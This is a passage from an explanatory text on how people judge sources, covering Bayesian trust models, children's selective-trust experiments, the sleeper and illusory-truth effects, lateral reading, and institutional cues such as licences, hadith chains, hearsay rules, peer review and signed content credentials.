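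Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't explain why people believed a claim less after an unreliable person supported it, by 0.72 points in one study and 1.73 in another. In the model, an unreliable source answers at random, so its support should leave belief unchanged. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, whose support counts against a claim. The valium scenario may exaggerate the drop in belief, since a drug addict has an obvious reason to recommend valium. But McGrew also thinks the assumption of random answers is unrealistic. An imperfect witness may be trying to tell the truth with poor eyesight, or trying to hide the truth, and neither would make the answers random.

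### How distrust can protect a mistake

The leaflet was right about spinach, but the patient now distrusts it because her own belief was wrong. Her mistake also makes it harder for her to learn about other things from the leaflet. Suppose it contains some unrelated advice, to which she initially gives a probability of 0.5. If she still thought the leaflet as likely to be reliable as not, reading the advice would raise that probability to 0.75. Now it rises only to 0.58.

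She could avoid this by judging sources by how often they have been right. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose makers can try it on many women and later see who was pregnant. This gives them both parts of the likelihood ratio. Someone would need a similar count to establish that the textbook is right 95% of the time. But many questions arise only once, such as whether Oswald killed Kennedy, and readers often never learn the answer. They then have to assume some general level of reliability or judge the source by whether its claims seem plausible.

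In Olsson's model, a reader raises her estimate of a source's accuracy when its reports agree with what she already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of a reader who starts at even odds on a claim and expects the source to be right about two-thirds of the time. After one report in favour of the claim, her confidence rises to 0.67. After a second identical report, it rises to 0.80, and her estimate of the source's accuracy rises to 0.70. She has checked neither report, so a source that was always wrong could have gained her trust in the same way.

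Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow compared simulated agents who adjust their trust like this with agents who assume that every source is right 66% of the time. They put 30, 60 or 90 agents in a network, gave them occasional evidence about a single claim, and let them share their views once they were more than 80% confident. The two kinds of agent were about equally accurate. But agents who adjusted their trust were more likely to polarise, with at least one almost certain that the claim was true and another almost certain that it was false, even though their only goal was accuracy. Communication increased polarisation for both kinds of agent, and more so in larger networks.

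Von Sydow and colleagues explain how the disagreement can become permanent. An agent who is confident enough may decide that a source on the other side is wrong more often than right. Every later objection from that source then strengthens the agent's original belief. In some of their simulations, 50 agents split into two stable camps this way.

This doesn't mean people should ignore content when they judge a source. Communication caused much more of the polarisation than adjusting trust did. The agents also treated their neighbours' reports as independent, so some of the polarisation may come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, as with the ten forum posts. Among von Sydow and colleagues' agents that started with accurate background knowledge, those that adjusted their trust did somewhat better than those that didn't. A pharmacist who distrusts a leaflet because it contradicts what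 she knows about vitamin K is probably right to do so, whereas the patient had only her family's advice to go on.

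## How do children and adults decide whom to believe?

The pharmacist who distrusts a leaflet knows enough about vitamin K to judge what it says. Young children know too little about most subjects to judge what they are told, yet they learn nearly all their words and many of their facts from other people. Psychologists have therefore tested whether children believe everyone equally.

### Who was right last time?

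In the usual experiment, a child watches two adults name familiar things, such as a ball or a shoe, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The adults then give different made-up names to an object the child has never seen, and the child says which name is correct. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) tried this with three- and four-year-olds in *Trust in Testimony*. Children who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong believed the accurate one about new objects, while the others chose indiscriminately.

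Few people are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how many mistakes the speakers made. They showed 41 children films of two women who each named four familiar objects. When shown a brush, for instance, one woman called it a brush and the other called it a plate. The women then gave different names to unfamiliar objects, such as a sprinkler attachment that one called a "dax" and the other a "wug". The table gives the share of trials on which children accepted the more accurate woman's name for the unfamiliar object. Guessing would give 50%.

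| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 and 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 and 0 | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds failed only when both women had made a mistake. Pasquini and colleagues infer that a single error makes a three-year-old distrust someone, so the child can't choose between two people who have each made one. When the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some children objected that this was true of both.

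The four-year-olds may have been counting errors, or they may just have trusted anyone who was always right and distrusted anyone who was always wrong. A second experiment, with 57 other children, ruled out the second explanation by including one woman who named three of four objects correctly and another who named only one correctly. Four-year-olds still accepted more new names from the more accurate woman, so they were doing something like what Hume recommended, if only over four cases. Three-year-olds could say which woman had been more accurate, but they accepted new names from both equally.

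The age difference doesn't seem to depend on understanding that people can hold false beliefs, which most three-year-olds don't yet grasp. Children who failed every question on a standard test of this understanding still favoured a woman who had made no mistakes.

### Accent, confidence and company

Children also use cues that have less to do with accuracy, such as accent. Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, filmed two bilingual actors who could each speak English with either an American or a Spanish accent. The actors swapped accents for different children, so an actor's face or manner couldn't explain the results. After listening to each actor for ten seconds, 23 American four- and five-year-olds watched them silently demonstrate different uses for strange objects, such as rolling a wooden juicer along a table or hammering with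 it. The children chose the use shown by the native-accented actor on about 67% of trials. In a second experiment, with 20 children, the actors read Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", so the children couldn't rely on how much sense each speaker made. They chose the native-accented actor's use on 70% of trials.

An accent may be a reasonable guide to who knows the local customs, but a speaker's accuracy is better evidence, and older preschoolers give it more weight. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) first let 61 children choose between a native and a foreign-accented speaker, and all age groups preferred the native one. For half the children, the native speaker then misnamed a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll while the other speaker named them correctly. After that, four-year-olds in this group chose the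 native speaker only 30% of the time and five-year-olds only 25%. Three-year-olds chose her 49% of the time, so they no longer preferred either speaker. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, found a similar change with age when one speaker was the child's own preschool teacher and the other was a teacher the child hardly knew.

Confidence is harder for children to ignore. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) had 96 four- and five-year-olds listen to two women talk about animals, one confidently and one hesitantly. Half the children knew nothing about the women's past accuracy, and they sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials. The other half had first heard the confident woman say that whales live in the ground and the hesitant one say that they live in the water. In later trials, children over about five years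 and two months sided with the confident woman 32% of the time, while younger children did so 49% of the time. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain why the younger children trusted her more, since most children could say afterwards who had been right, and age made little difference to this.

Adults can consider how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy, which is better than simply preferring accuracy to confidence. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One had been confident both times, while the other had hesitated over her mistake. Adults later trusted the second witness, because her confidence was a guide to whether she was right. Five- and six-year-olds trusted the witness who was always confident, and so did adults who had to do another mental task at the same time.

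When children don't know how accurate people have been in the past, they can use agreement among them to decide whom to believe. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed 32 children four women who were asked to pick out, say, a "modi" from three unfamiliar objects. Three pointed to one object and the fourth to another. The children sided with the majority on about 69% of trials, where guessing would give 33%. Two of the majority then left, and the children still preferred the remaining one to the dissenter, though by a smaller margin. A second experiment, with 33 children, produced similar results even though the dissenter pointed with both hands, so that each chosen object had two hands pointing at it. It remains unclear whether the children would have discounted a majority who had merely copied one another, as readers should discount copied forum posts.

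Expertise is harder for a child to judge, because someone can be reliable on one subject and not on another. In *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Lutz and Keil (2002) tested 104 children aged three to five. All age groups could work out what a doctor or a car mechanic would know about things that anyone can observe. Four- and five-year-olds could also work out which of the two would understand a related scientific principle, but they struggled to do this for unfamiliar kinds of expert.

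Most of these experiments are small. In *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019), Tong, Wang and Danovitch statistically combined the results of 88 of them from 51 studies. Children aged three to six showed a medium-to-large preference for knowledgeable speakers and for speakers with attractive social characteristics. When the more knowledgeable speaker had the less attractive social characteristics, older children consistently preferred that speaker, but three-year-olds did not.

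A child who chooses to believe one speaker over another may still believe either of them when she meets that person alone. Kinzler and colleagues note that children sometimes trust an adult's word over what they can see. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots according to how accurate the devices had been, but generally trusted people even after those people had made mistakes. Preschoolers seem to start from something like Reid's principle of credulity and to use a speaker's record mainly when they have a reason to compare speakers.

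### Learning from a teacher

A child can also learn what kind of claim a person is making from how they deliver it. If an adult drinks from a strange cup, a baby might learn that this adult is thirsty or that cups of this sort are for drinking. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that infants come prepared to tell these two kinds of lesson apart. On their theory, infants notice *ostensive signals*, such as eye contact, which show that someone is addressing them. They then expect the person to refer to something, and they tend to treat what they learn as true of a whole kind of thing.

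The review *Social cognition* describes an experiment that fits the theory. Infants readily learned to switch on a light by pressing it with their heads if the adult who demonstrated this had first made eye contact, but hardly any copied the action otherwise.

Much of the dispute over the theory concerns a simpler behaviour, looking where somebody else looks. Senju and Csibra found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after eye contact or baby talk, but not after an animation that caught their attention. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* notes that other researchers later replicated this with infants in Vanuatu, which makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on Western parenting. But in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) had an adult look down and shiver before turning towards an object. Six-month-olds followed her gaze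 even though she had never looked at them, but not when she only looked down first. Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that infants need to be attentive, but don't need a sign that somebody is communicating. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* found only a few studies that compare the two explanations directly, and their results were inconsistent.

In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, Heyes (2016) accepts that infants respond strongly to eye contact and baby talk but doubts that these responses evolved for teaching. Lemurs and chickens also react differently to a direct gaze, and newly hatched quail prefer sounds that answer their own calls. She thinks such responses originally served social bonding, and that children learn through experience to use them in lessons.

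The most important question for testimony is whether children treat a lesson as general knowledge, and none of this settles it. A shivering adult can get a baby to look at an object, but that doesn't show what the baby concludes about the object. *Preschoolers Use Intentional and Pedagogical Cues to Guide Inductive Inferences and Exploration* (2012), by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman, provides more direct evidence. An adult picked up paper clips with a magnetic block, and the children then received identical-looking blocks that didn't work. They kept trying for longer if the adult had deliberately taught them about the first block than if she had seemed to discover the magnet by accident. The lesson had apparently persuaded them that all such blocks were magnetic.

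Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed that children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. For *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), they gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy made of tubes with four hidden functions, including a squeaker. The experimenter told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With others, she seemed to set off the squeaker by accident, or demonstrated nothing. The children she had taught explored the toy less and found fewer of its other functions.

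The children's inference was sensible, because a teacher who knows a toy and sets out to explain it would normally show everything interesting about it. A lesson that stops at the squeaker is therefore evidence that there is nothing else to find, while an accidental squeak is not. In another condition, the experimenter gave the same lesson but broke off immediately afterwards, as if she had something else to do. These children explored more than those whose lesson was not interrupted, presumably because they thought she might have had more to show them. All the children had seen the same squeak, so the differences in how much they explored came from what they thought the adult was doing.

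### When adults lose the source

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported the classic experiment on adults in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave American students articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could soon build a nuclear-powered submarine. Students who read the same side of a question read the same text, but some saw it attributed to a respected source and others to a dubious one. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's view when students trusted the source, against about 7% when they didn't. Both groups did about equally well on a test of what the articles said, which shows that students had taken in the information from the distrusted sources but believed it less.

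Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources.

Later researchers often failed to find the effect, and some doubted that it existed. G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the available experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and found that it occurs under fairly specific conditions. The arguments have to be persuasive, and the reason for distrust has to be strong enough to reduce belief at first. The effect is larger when readers think carefully about the message and learn that the source is poor only after reading it. By then they have absorbed the arguments, and they forget the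 warning faster than the arguments.

People lose track of sources because memory doesn't usually store a claim with a label saying where it came from. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argue that people infer a memory's source from its qualities. A memory of something seen usually contains more colour, place and sensory detail than a memory of something imagined, while imagining leaves traces of mental effort. Someone who remembers the advice about spinach along with a diagram of the liver may decide that she read it in a textbook. She usually does this quickly and without noticing. She can also reason it out, for instance by recalling that she has never owned a textbook, but that takes time and a motive.

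This theory predicts that people will sometimes have useful information about a source and fail to use it. Lindsay and Johnson had found an example in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989). Their participants looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. When asked whether they had seen each object, participants often said yes to things they had only read about. They made far fewer such mistakes when asked whether each object came from the picture, the text or both. They had remembered enough detail to tell the sources apart, but the simpler question hadn't prompted them to look for it.

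Very young children can sometimes revise a belief when they learn more about its source. In *Knowing How You Know*, toddlers of about two and a half learned new words from a speaker, then heard that speaker name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. Those who heard the mistakes were less likely to accept the words they had already learned. However, the toddlers found out about the speaker's accuracy within minutes, while Hovland and Weiss's students had a month to forget the source.

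### Repetition

When a claim has no source, people tend to judge it by how familiar it feels. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed this in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). Students rated plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated, but most were new each time. On a seven-point scale, average belief in the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while belief in the others showed no such rise. *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), a review by Alice Dechêne and colleagues of 51 studies of this *illusory truth effect*, found a medium-sized effect overall.

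The usual explanation is that people read a familiar sentence more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The habit has some basis, because there are usually more ways to get a fact wrong than right, so true statements may recur more often than any particular false one. But reading the same statement a second time adds no evidence, just as a copied forum post has a likelihood ratio of 1.

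*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, reports that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer on a separate test. One such statement was that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, which seemed truer when repeated even to people who knew what a kilt was. They apparently relied on familiarity when they could have used their knowledge.

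Repetition can make a false claim seem more accurate even when the claim comes with a warning. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand showed people false news headlines in the format of Facebook posts for *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018). Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it carried a label saying that fact-checkers disputed it. The increase was small, and most people still disbelieved most of the false headlines. Repetition had no effect on completely absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square.

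### Are people gullible?

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and six colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds that people can't be very gullible. Listeners benefit from communication only if what they hear is usually true, while speakers often gain by misleading them. If listeners had believed everything, liars would have exploited them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners must be able to screen what they hear. They call this ability *epistemic vigilance*.

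Listeners can be vigilant towards both the source of a claim and its content. Vigilance towards the source means asking whether a speaker is competent and whether she means well. A brilliant doctor may want to sell a useless treatment, and a loving grandmother may be ill-informed. Vigilance towards the content means checking a claim against what the listener already believes. If the claim conflicts with those beliefs, the listener can reject it, lower her opinion of the speaker or change her own mind. The right choice depends on how confident she was in her belief and in the speaker.

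Vigilance towards content also explains why people bother to argue. A speaker whom nobody trusts can still offer reasons that listeners can assess for themselves. Sperber and colleagues describe people as vigilant but not constantly suspicious. They compare the listener to someone walking down a busy street, who trusts strangers not to bump into her but will notice if one of them staggers.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following the philosopher Spinoza, held the opposing view that people believe whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert and colleagues taught participants invented definitions, such as "a monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. Sometimes a tone interrupted the participants, and they had to press a button. The interruption made them more likely to remember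 false definitions as true, but not true ones as false.

That result may depend on the statements used. A person learns almost nothing from being told that a monishna isn't a star, so she has little reason to remember it. In *On the Possibility of Suspending Belief* (2005), Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements that are informative when false, such as one about whether a person owns a television. With these statements, interruptions no longer had this effect.

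Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extends the case to mass persuasion in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). A review of field experiments in American general elections put the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate at about zero. Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism mainly in places where it was already common. Mercier adds that people often hold strange beliefs without acting on them. Many Americans said they believed a rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding abducted children, but almost none of them acted as if children were really in danger. He thinks people are more often too stubborn than too trusting. In experiments, people given advice from someone just as well informed typically move less than halfway towards it, although moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

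But stubbornness doesn't help people judge a subject they have no opinion on, and they can respond to things that merely look like expertise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) cites experiments in which non-experts rated research more highly when it contained a meaningless equation, and found bad explanations more convincing when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

Mercier's evidence mostly concerns matters on which people already had views and could hear the other side. The experiments on repetition mostly use trivia that participants had no strong reason to check. A voter choosing between two parties is closer to the first situation, while a patient who has just heard of warfarin is closer to the second. The patient can probably judge a source when she meets one, since even four-year-olds can do this in simple cases. But she may be misled some weeks later, when she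 has forgotten where she read the advice about spinach and it merely sounds familiar.

### Leaving the page

Even careful readers can misjudge an unfamiliar source if they look for evidence in the wrong place. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), the education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites while thinking aloud.

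One task was to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its name is nearly as impressive and its website looked just as professional. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while many of the historians were undecided and most of the students preferred the College.

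The students and many of the historians read *vertically*. They stayed on the page and examined its layout, references, tone and description of who wrote it, all of which an organisation can control to seem trustworthy. The fact-checkers read *laterally*. They soon left an unfamiliar page and opened new tabs to see what other people said about the organisation, returning to the article only once they knew whose it was. On another task, the fact-checkers discovered that a website about the minimum wage belonged to a public relations firm working for the restaurant industry. Fewer than half of the students discovered this.

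The historians' difficulty is surprising because they judge documents for a living. But in an archive, they usually have a limited set of papers and good reason to read each one closely. On the web, close reading can be a mistake because it gives an unknown author more time to influence the reader. The sleeper effect is another reason to look up the author first.

Lateral reading is also fairly easy to teach. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues reported that six lessons improved the judgment of American high-school students, compared with others who had their usual classes. But a search may turn up ten pages that all repeat one press release, and a reader who doesn't know which outside sources to trust has to judge those too. She also needs something to search for, such as a name or a web address. If all she has is an unsigned paragraph copied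 into a file, she can look up the claim but not who made it.

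## What do institutions add to a speaker's word?

When the fact-checkers left a page to find out who was behind it, they were mostly looking for institutions. An institution lets a reader rely on other people's work in choosing, checking and disciplining speakers. For the pharmacology textbook, a university examined the author, an editor asked other pharmacologists to read the chapters, and the publisher stood to lose sales if doctors found dangerous mistakes. The patient on warfarin saw none of this work, only the author's name and credentials and the publisher's logo.

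| What the institution does | What the reader sees | What it stands for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects who may speak | A degree or licence | Someone tested this person's competence | People buy fake degrees or speak outside their field |
| Checks before publication | The name of a journal or publisher | Editors or experts examined the text | The journal only pretends to check, or reviewers miss the fault |
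| Punishes afterwards | A retraction, a libel judgment or a lost licence, but usually nothing | The speaker has something to lose | Nobody notices the fault, or the penalty comes years late |
| Keeps a record of custody | A seal, a signature or a list of earlier holders | The item came from where its holder claims | Someone forges the record, or keeps an honest record of a false item |

### Cost and loss

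A licence is evidence of competence only if incompetent people find it harder to get. Suppose 60% of people who understand drugs well hold a pharmacy licence, against 3% of people who don't. A licence then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If a website starts selling convincing copies for $50, the two groups become almost equally likely to have one, and the ratio falls towards 1. Michael Spence made the general point in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A cue separates good sources from bad ones when getting it is worth the money and effort for the good ones but not for the bad ones. A high price alone isn't enough, because a $10,000 licence that anyone could buy would show only that its holder could afford it.

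Competent people can also lie, but the risk of losing a licence can deter them. Suppose a company offers a doctor $10,000 to recommend a useless supplement, and her licence is worth $1 million in future earnings. If she has a 2% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the company is offering. If the chance is 0.5%, her expected loss is $5,000, and she needs some other reason to be honest. Someone who posts anonymously on a forum has no licence to lose, though a regular member may have a reputation.

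### Chains of transmitters

Muslim scholars developed one of the most thorough systems for judging sources. A *hadith* is a report of something that Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. It comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. One *isnad* runs from Muhammad ibn Yusuf back through Sufyan, Abu al-Zinad, Musa ibn Abi Uthman and Musa's father to Abu Hurayra, a companion of the Prophet. According to a statement attributed to the early scholar Ibn Sirin, nobody asked for these names until civil war broke out. People then asked for them so that they could accept reports from the orthodox and reject those from heretics.

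A critic first checked that the chain of narrators was unbroken. If a narrator claimed to have heard something from a teacher who had since died, the critic asked when and where they had met, and checked the answer against the known dates of the teacher's travels and death. He then judged each narrator's uprightness, meaning his honesty and conduct, and his precision, meaning the quality of his memory and notes. He might check the narrator's reports with a living teacher, ask the narrator to repeat them later, or secretly alter the wording to see whether the narrator noticed.

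Critics graded narrators from "reliable" through "weak" to "liar" and recorded the grades in biographical dictionaries, one of which has more than 30,000 entries. A slightly weak narrator could still support a report that others had also passed on. Critics counted it against a narrator if nobody knew his standing, so they were closer to the reductionists than to Reid.

They had good reason to examine every narrator in the chain. If each of six narrators passes on a report accurately 95% of the time, and nobody corrects anyone else's mistakes, the report reaches the end intact only 74% of the time. If one of the six is accurate only half the time, this drops to 39%.

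The traditional method had a gap at the start of the chain, because critics held on religious grounds that the Prophet's companions were trustworthy and didn't investigate them. Forgery was a larger problem. Modern historians think that people invented or improved chains much more often than scholars once assumed, for example by adding early names to connect a saying with somebody more prestigious. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that chains "grew backwards" in this way. As critics came to insist on complete chains reaching Muhammad, people had more reason to supply them. An incomplete chain from that period may therefore be more likely to be genuine, since nobody had filled in the missing names.

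Since the 1990s, some historians have studied a report's chains of narrators together with its wording. If the versions that came through one narrator share an odd phrase that other versions lack, the chains probably reflect how the report was really passed on, because faking this pattern across many versions would be much harder than adding a name to a chain.

### Second-hand reports in court

By default, American federal courts exclude most second-hand reports. *Hearsay* is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Suppose a neighbour testifies that the patient's husband told him she had stopped taking her warfarin. The husband's statement is hearsay if a lawyer uses it to prove that she had stopped, but not if the lawyer only wants to prove that the husband could still speak that day.

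The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) explain that a witness can perceive, remember or describe an event wrongly. Courts try to limit these errors by making witnesses swear an oath, appear in person and answer the other side's questions. But the drafters call faith in cross-examination a "belief, or perhaps hope", and they accept that some evidence given without these safeguards is better than much of the evidence given with them.

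The University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* therefore sets out many exceptions to the rules. Most apply when something else makes the statement trustworthy. A court can accept a hospital record if someone with knowledge of the events made it at about the time they happened, as a regular part of the hospital's work. If a speaker is unavailable, the court can accept a statement so damaging to her own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it was true.

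The hearsay rule also has an exception for textbooks. A lawyer can have the passage about spinach read aloud if an expert witness relies on it or answers questions about it, and someone establishes that the book is a reliable authority. When one report contains another, each needs its own exception, much as each narrator in an isnad had to pass inspection.

A party must also show that an item is what they claim it is. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) requires only enough evidence for a jury to find the item genuine. For drugs that police have seized, this can mean accounting for everyone who held them until the trial. Some items need no outside proof. The drafters accepted official seals because forging one is a crime and fairly easy to detect, and newspapers because they thought forgery was very unlikely. They added that establishing that a newspaper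 is genuine doesn't settle who is responsible for its contents.

Generative AI has made some of these assumptions less safe. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, said newspapers and other publications were the items most obviously at risk from *deepfakes*, or convincing AI forgeries. Under its draft rule, a party who alleges a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely genuine than not. The committee has not proposed adopting the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having faced the problem.

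The initial hurdle exists because people can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario case in which the court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

Inspecting the item more closely probably won't solve either problem. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, tried to tell real images, videos, recordings and texts from AI-generated ones. They did slightly worse than chance, and legal training made no difference. The researchers want courts to ask routinely where an item came from and who has held it when someone gives a specific reason for suspicion, which is close to what the fact-checkers did with websites.

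### Peer review and its imitators

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, an editor screens it and sends it to a few specialist reviewers, who recommend accepting, changing or rejecting it. Reviewers usually see a description of the experiment but seldom the raw data, so they are better able to catch bad reasoning than invented results. If somebody later shows that the results are wrong or invented, the journal can issue a *retraction*, a notice that readers shouldn't rely on the paper.

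People have found ways to imitate or corrupt each step. *Nothing but the Truth* (Oransky and Allen, 2026) mentions authors who review their own manuscripts. Paper mills sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. According to a news report reposted by Currier, Reese Richardson and colleagues listed 30,000 papers that journals had retracted or that showed signs of coming from a mill, and found clusters of editors and authors who often worked together.

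*Predatory journals* charge authors a fee and publish almost anything. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a deliberately flawed paper about a cancer drug to 304 journals, and 157 accepted it. Other fraudsters hijack a real journal's name, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) counted more than 300 hijacked journals. Journals also advertise their standing with an *impact factor*, which measures how often other papers cite their recent articles, but this number can be worthless. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) drew attention to 20,000 journals with dubious impact factors.

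Retractions are rare overall. Journals have retracted about 31,000 of the 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, or roughly three in every 10,000. But they often come in large batches:

- Almost 8,000 papers in the health and basic life sciences in 2023, according to The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates*.
- 2,923 papers from one publisher, Springer Nature, in 2024, according to Retraction Watch.
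- 620 articles from one journal, *Heliyon*, in 2025, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, which counted only 24 retractions there the year before.

These figures depend on how hard publishers look for problems as well as on how many problems there are. A journal that has never retracted anything may be excellent, or it may never have investigated a complaint.

The penalties can also come late. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and removed it from the index in May 2025. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted those papers in October 2026, during an investigation into suspected paper mills. Anyone who had trusted them because the journal was indexed was relying on a cue that the journal later lost. Someone who saved a copy before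 the retraction may never learn of it, because the old copy doesn't show the notice.

In *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Sami reports that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, blames careers that depend on how often and where people publish. When an institution rewards people for having a cue, it also rewards them for faking it. The hadith critics faced a similar difficulty.

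### Status and trust

Institutional cues can reflect status as well as competence. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how prejudice leads hearers to give some speakers less credibility than they deserve. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves a truthful Black defendant. Such prejudice can also affect who gets credentials. The University of Edinburgh let a group of women study medicine from 1869 but refused to give them degrees. A patient who trusted only doctors with degrees would have distrusted these women for a reason unrelated to their medical knowledge.

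An author's status can also influence peer review itself. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked more than 500 researchers to review the same finance paper. Of the reviewers who saw only the name of its little-known author, 65% recommended rejecting it, compared with 23% of those who saw only the name of his co-author, a Nobel laureate, and 48% of those who saw no name. A reader who gives weight to both the laureate's name and the journal's approval may therefore be counting the same reputation twice.

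One reply is that readers should calibrate these cues better. Ignoring them would leave people to judge strangers by accent and confidence, which are usually worse guides. Suppose that 80% of competent men and 2% of incompetent men get a medical degree, and that a barrier divides both rates by eight for women, to 10% and 0.25%. Having a degree then multiplies the odds of competence by 40 for both. Lacking one multiplies a man's odds by about 0.2 and a woman's by about 0.9. A reader who knows about the barrier should therefore trust the degree as much as ever but barely count its absence against a woman.

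This reply seems right but incomplete. Calibration helps a reader weigh only the claims that reach her, so it can't help with a paper that no journal would publish.

Readers also differ in how much they trust institutions. The Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, down from 87% in April 2020. In September 2025, Gallup found that 28% had at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figure was 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans. A newspaper's name can therefore raise one reader's confidence in a story and lower another's, though the paper is equally accurate for both.

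### Signed files

The newest cue of this kind is a record of custody attached to a digital file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for *content credentials*. A camera that follows the standard records details such as the date and the device, computes a *hash* (a short code calculated from the image), and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the signer.

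If someone alters the image without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed record and links it to the earlier one, so the file carries a chain of records something like an isnad.

A valid credential shows who signed a file and what they recorded about its changes, but it is not evidence that the content is true. A signed photograph of a leaflet that forbids spinach may show that the leaflet exists, even if its advice is wrong. The signature itself can also be misleading. In 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates.

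More devices and programs now create credentials, but viewers still seldom see them. Leica sold the first camera with them in 2023, Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to photographs since 2025, and OpenAI adds them to images its models generate. Many websites delete the credentials when someone uploads a file. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Starting in January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to show credentials. For now, most genuine pictures have none, so their absence is not a reason to distrust a picture.

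### Tracing claims and scoring speakers

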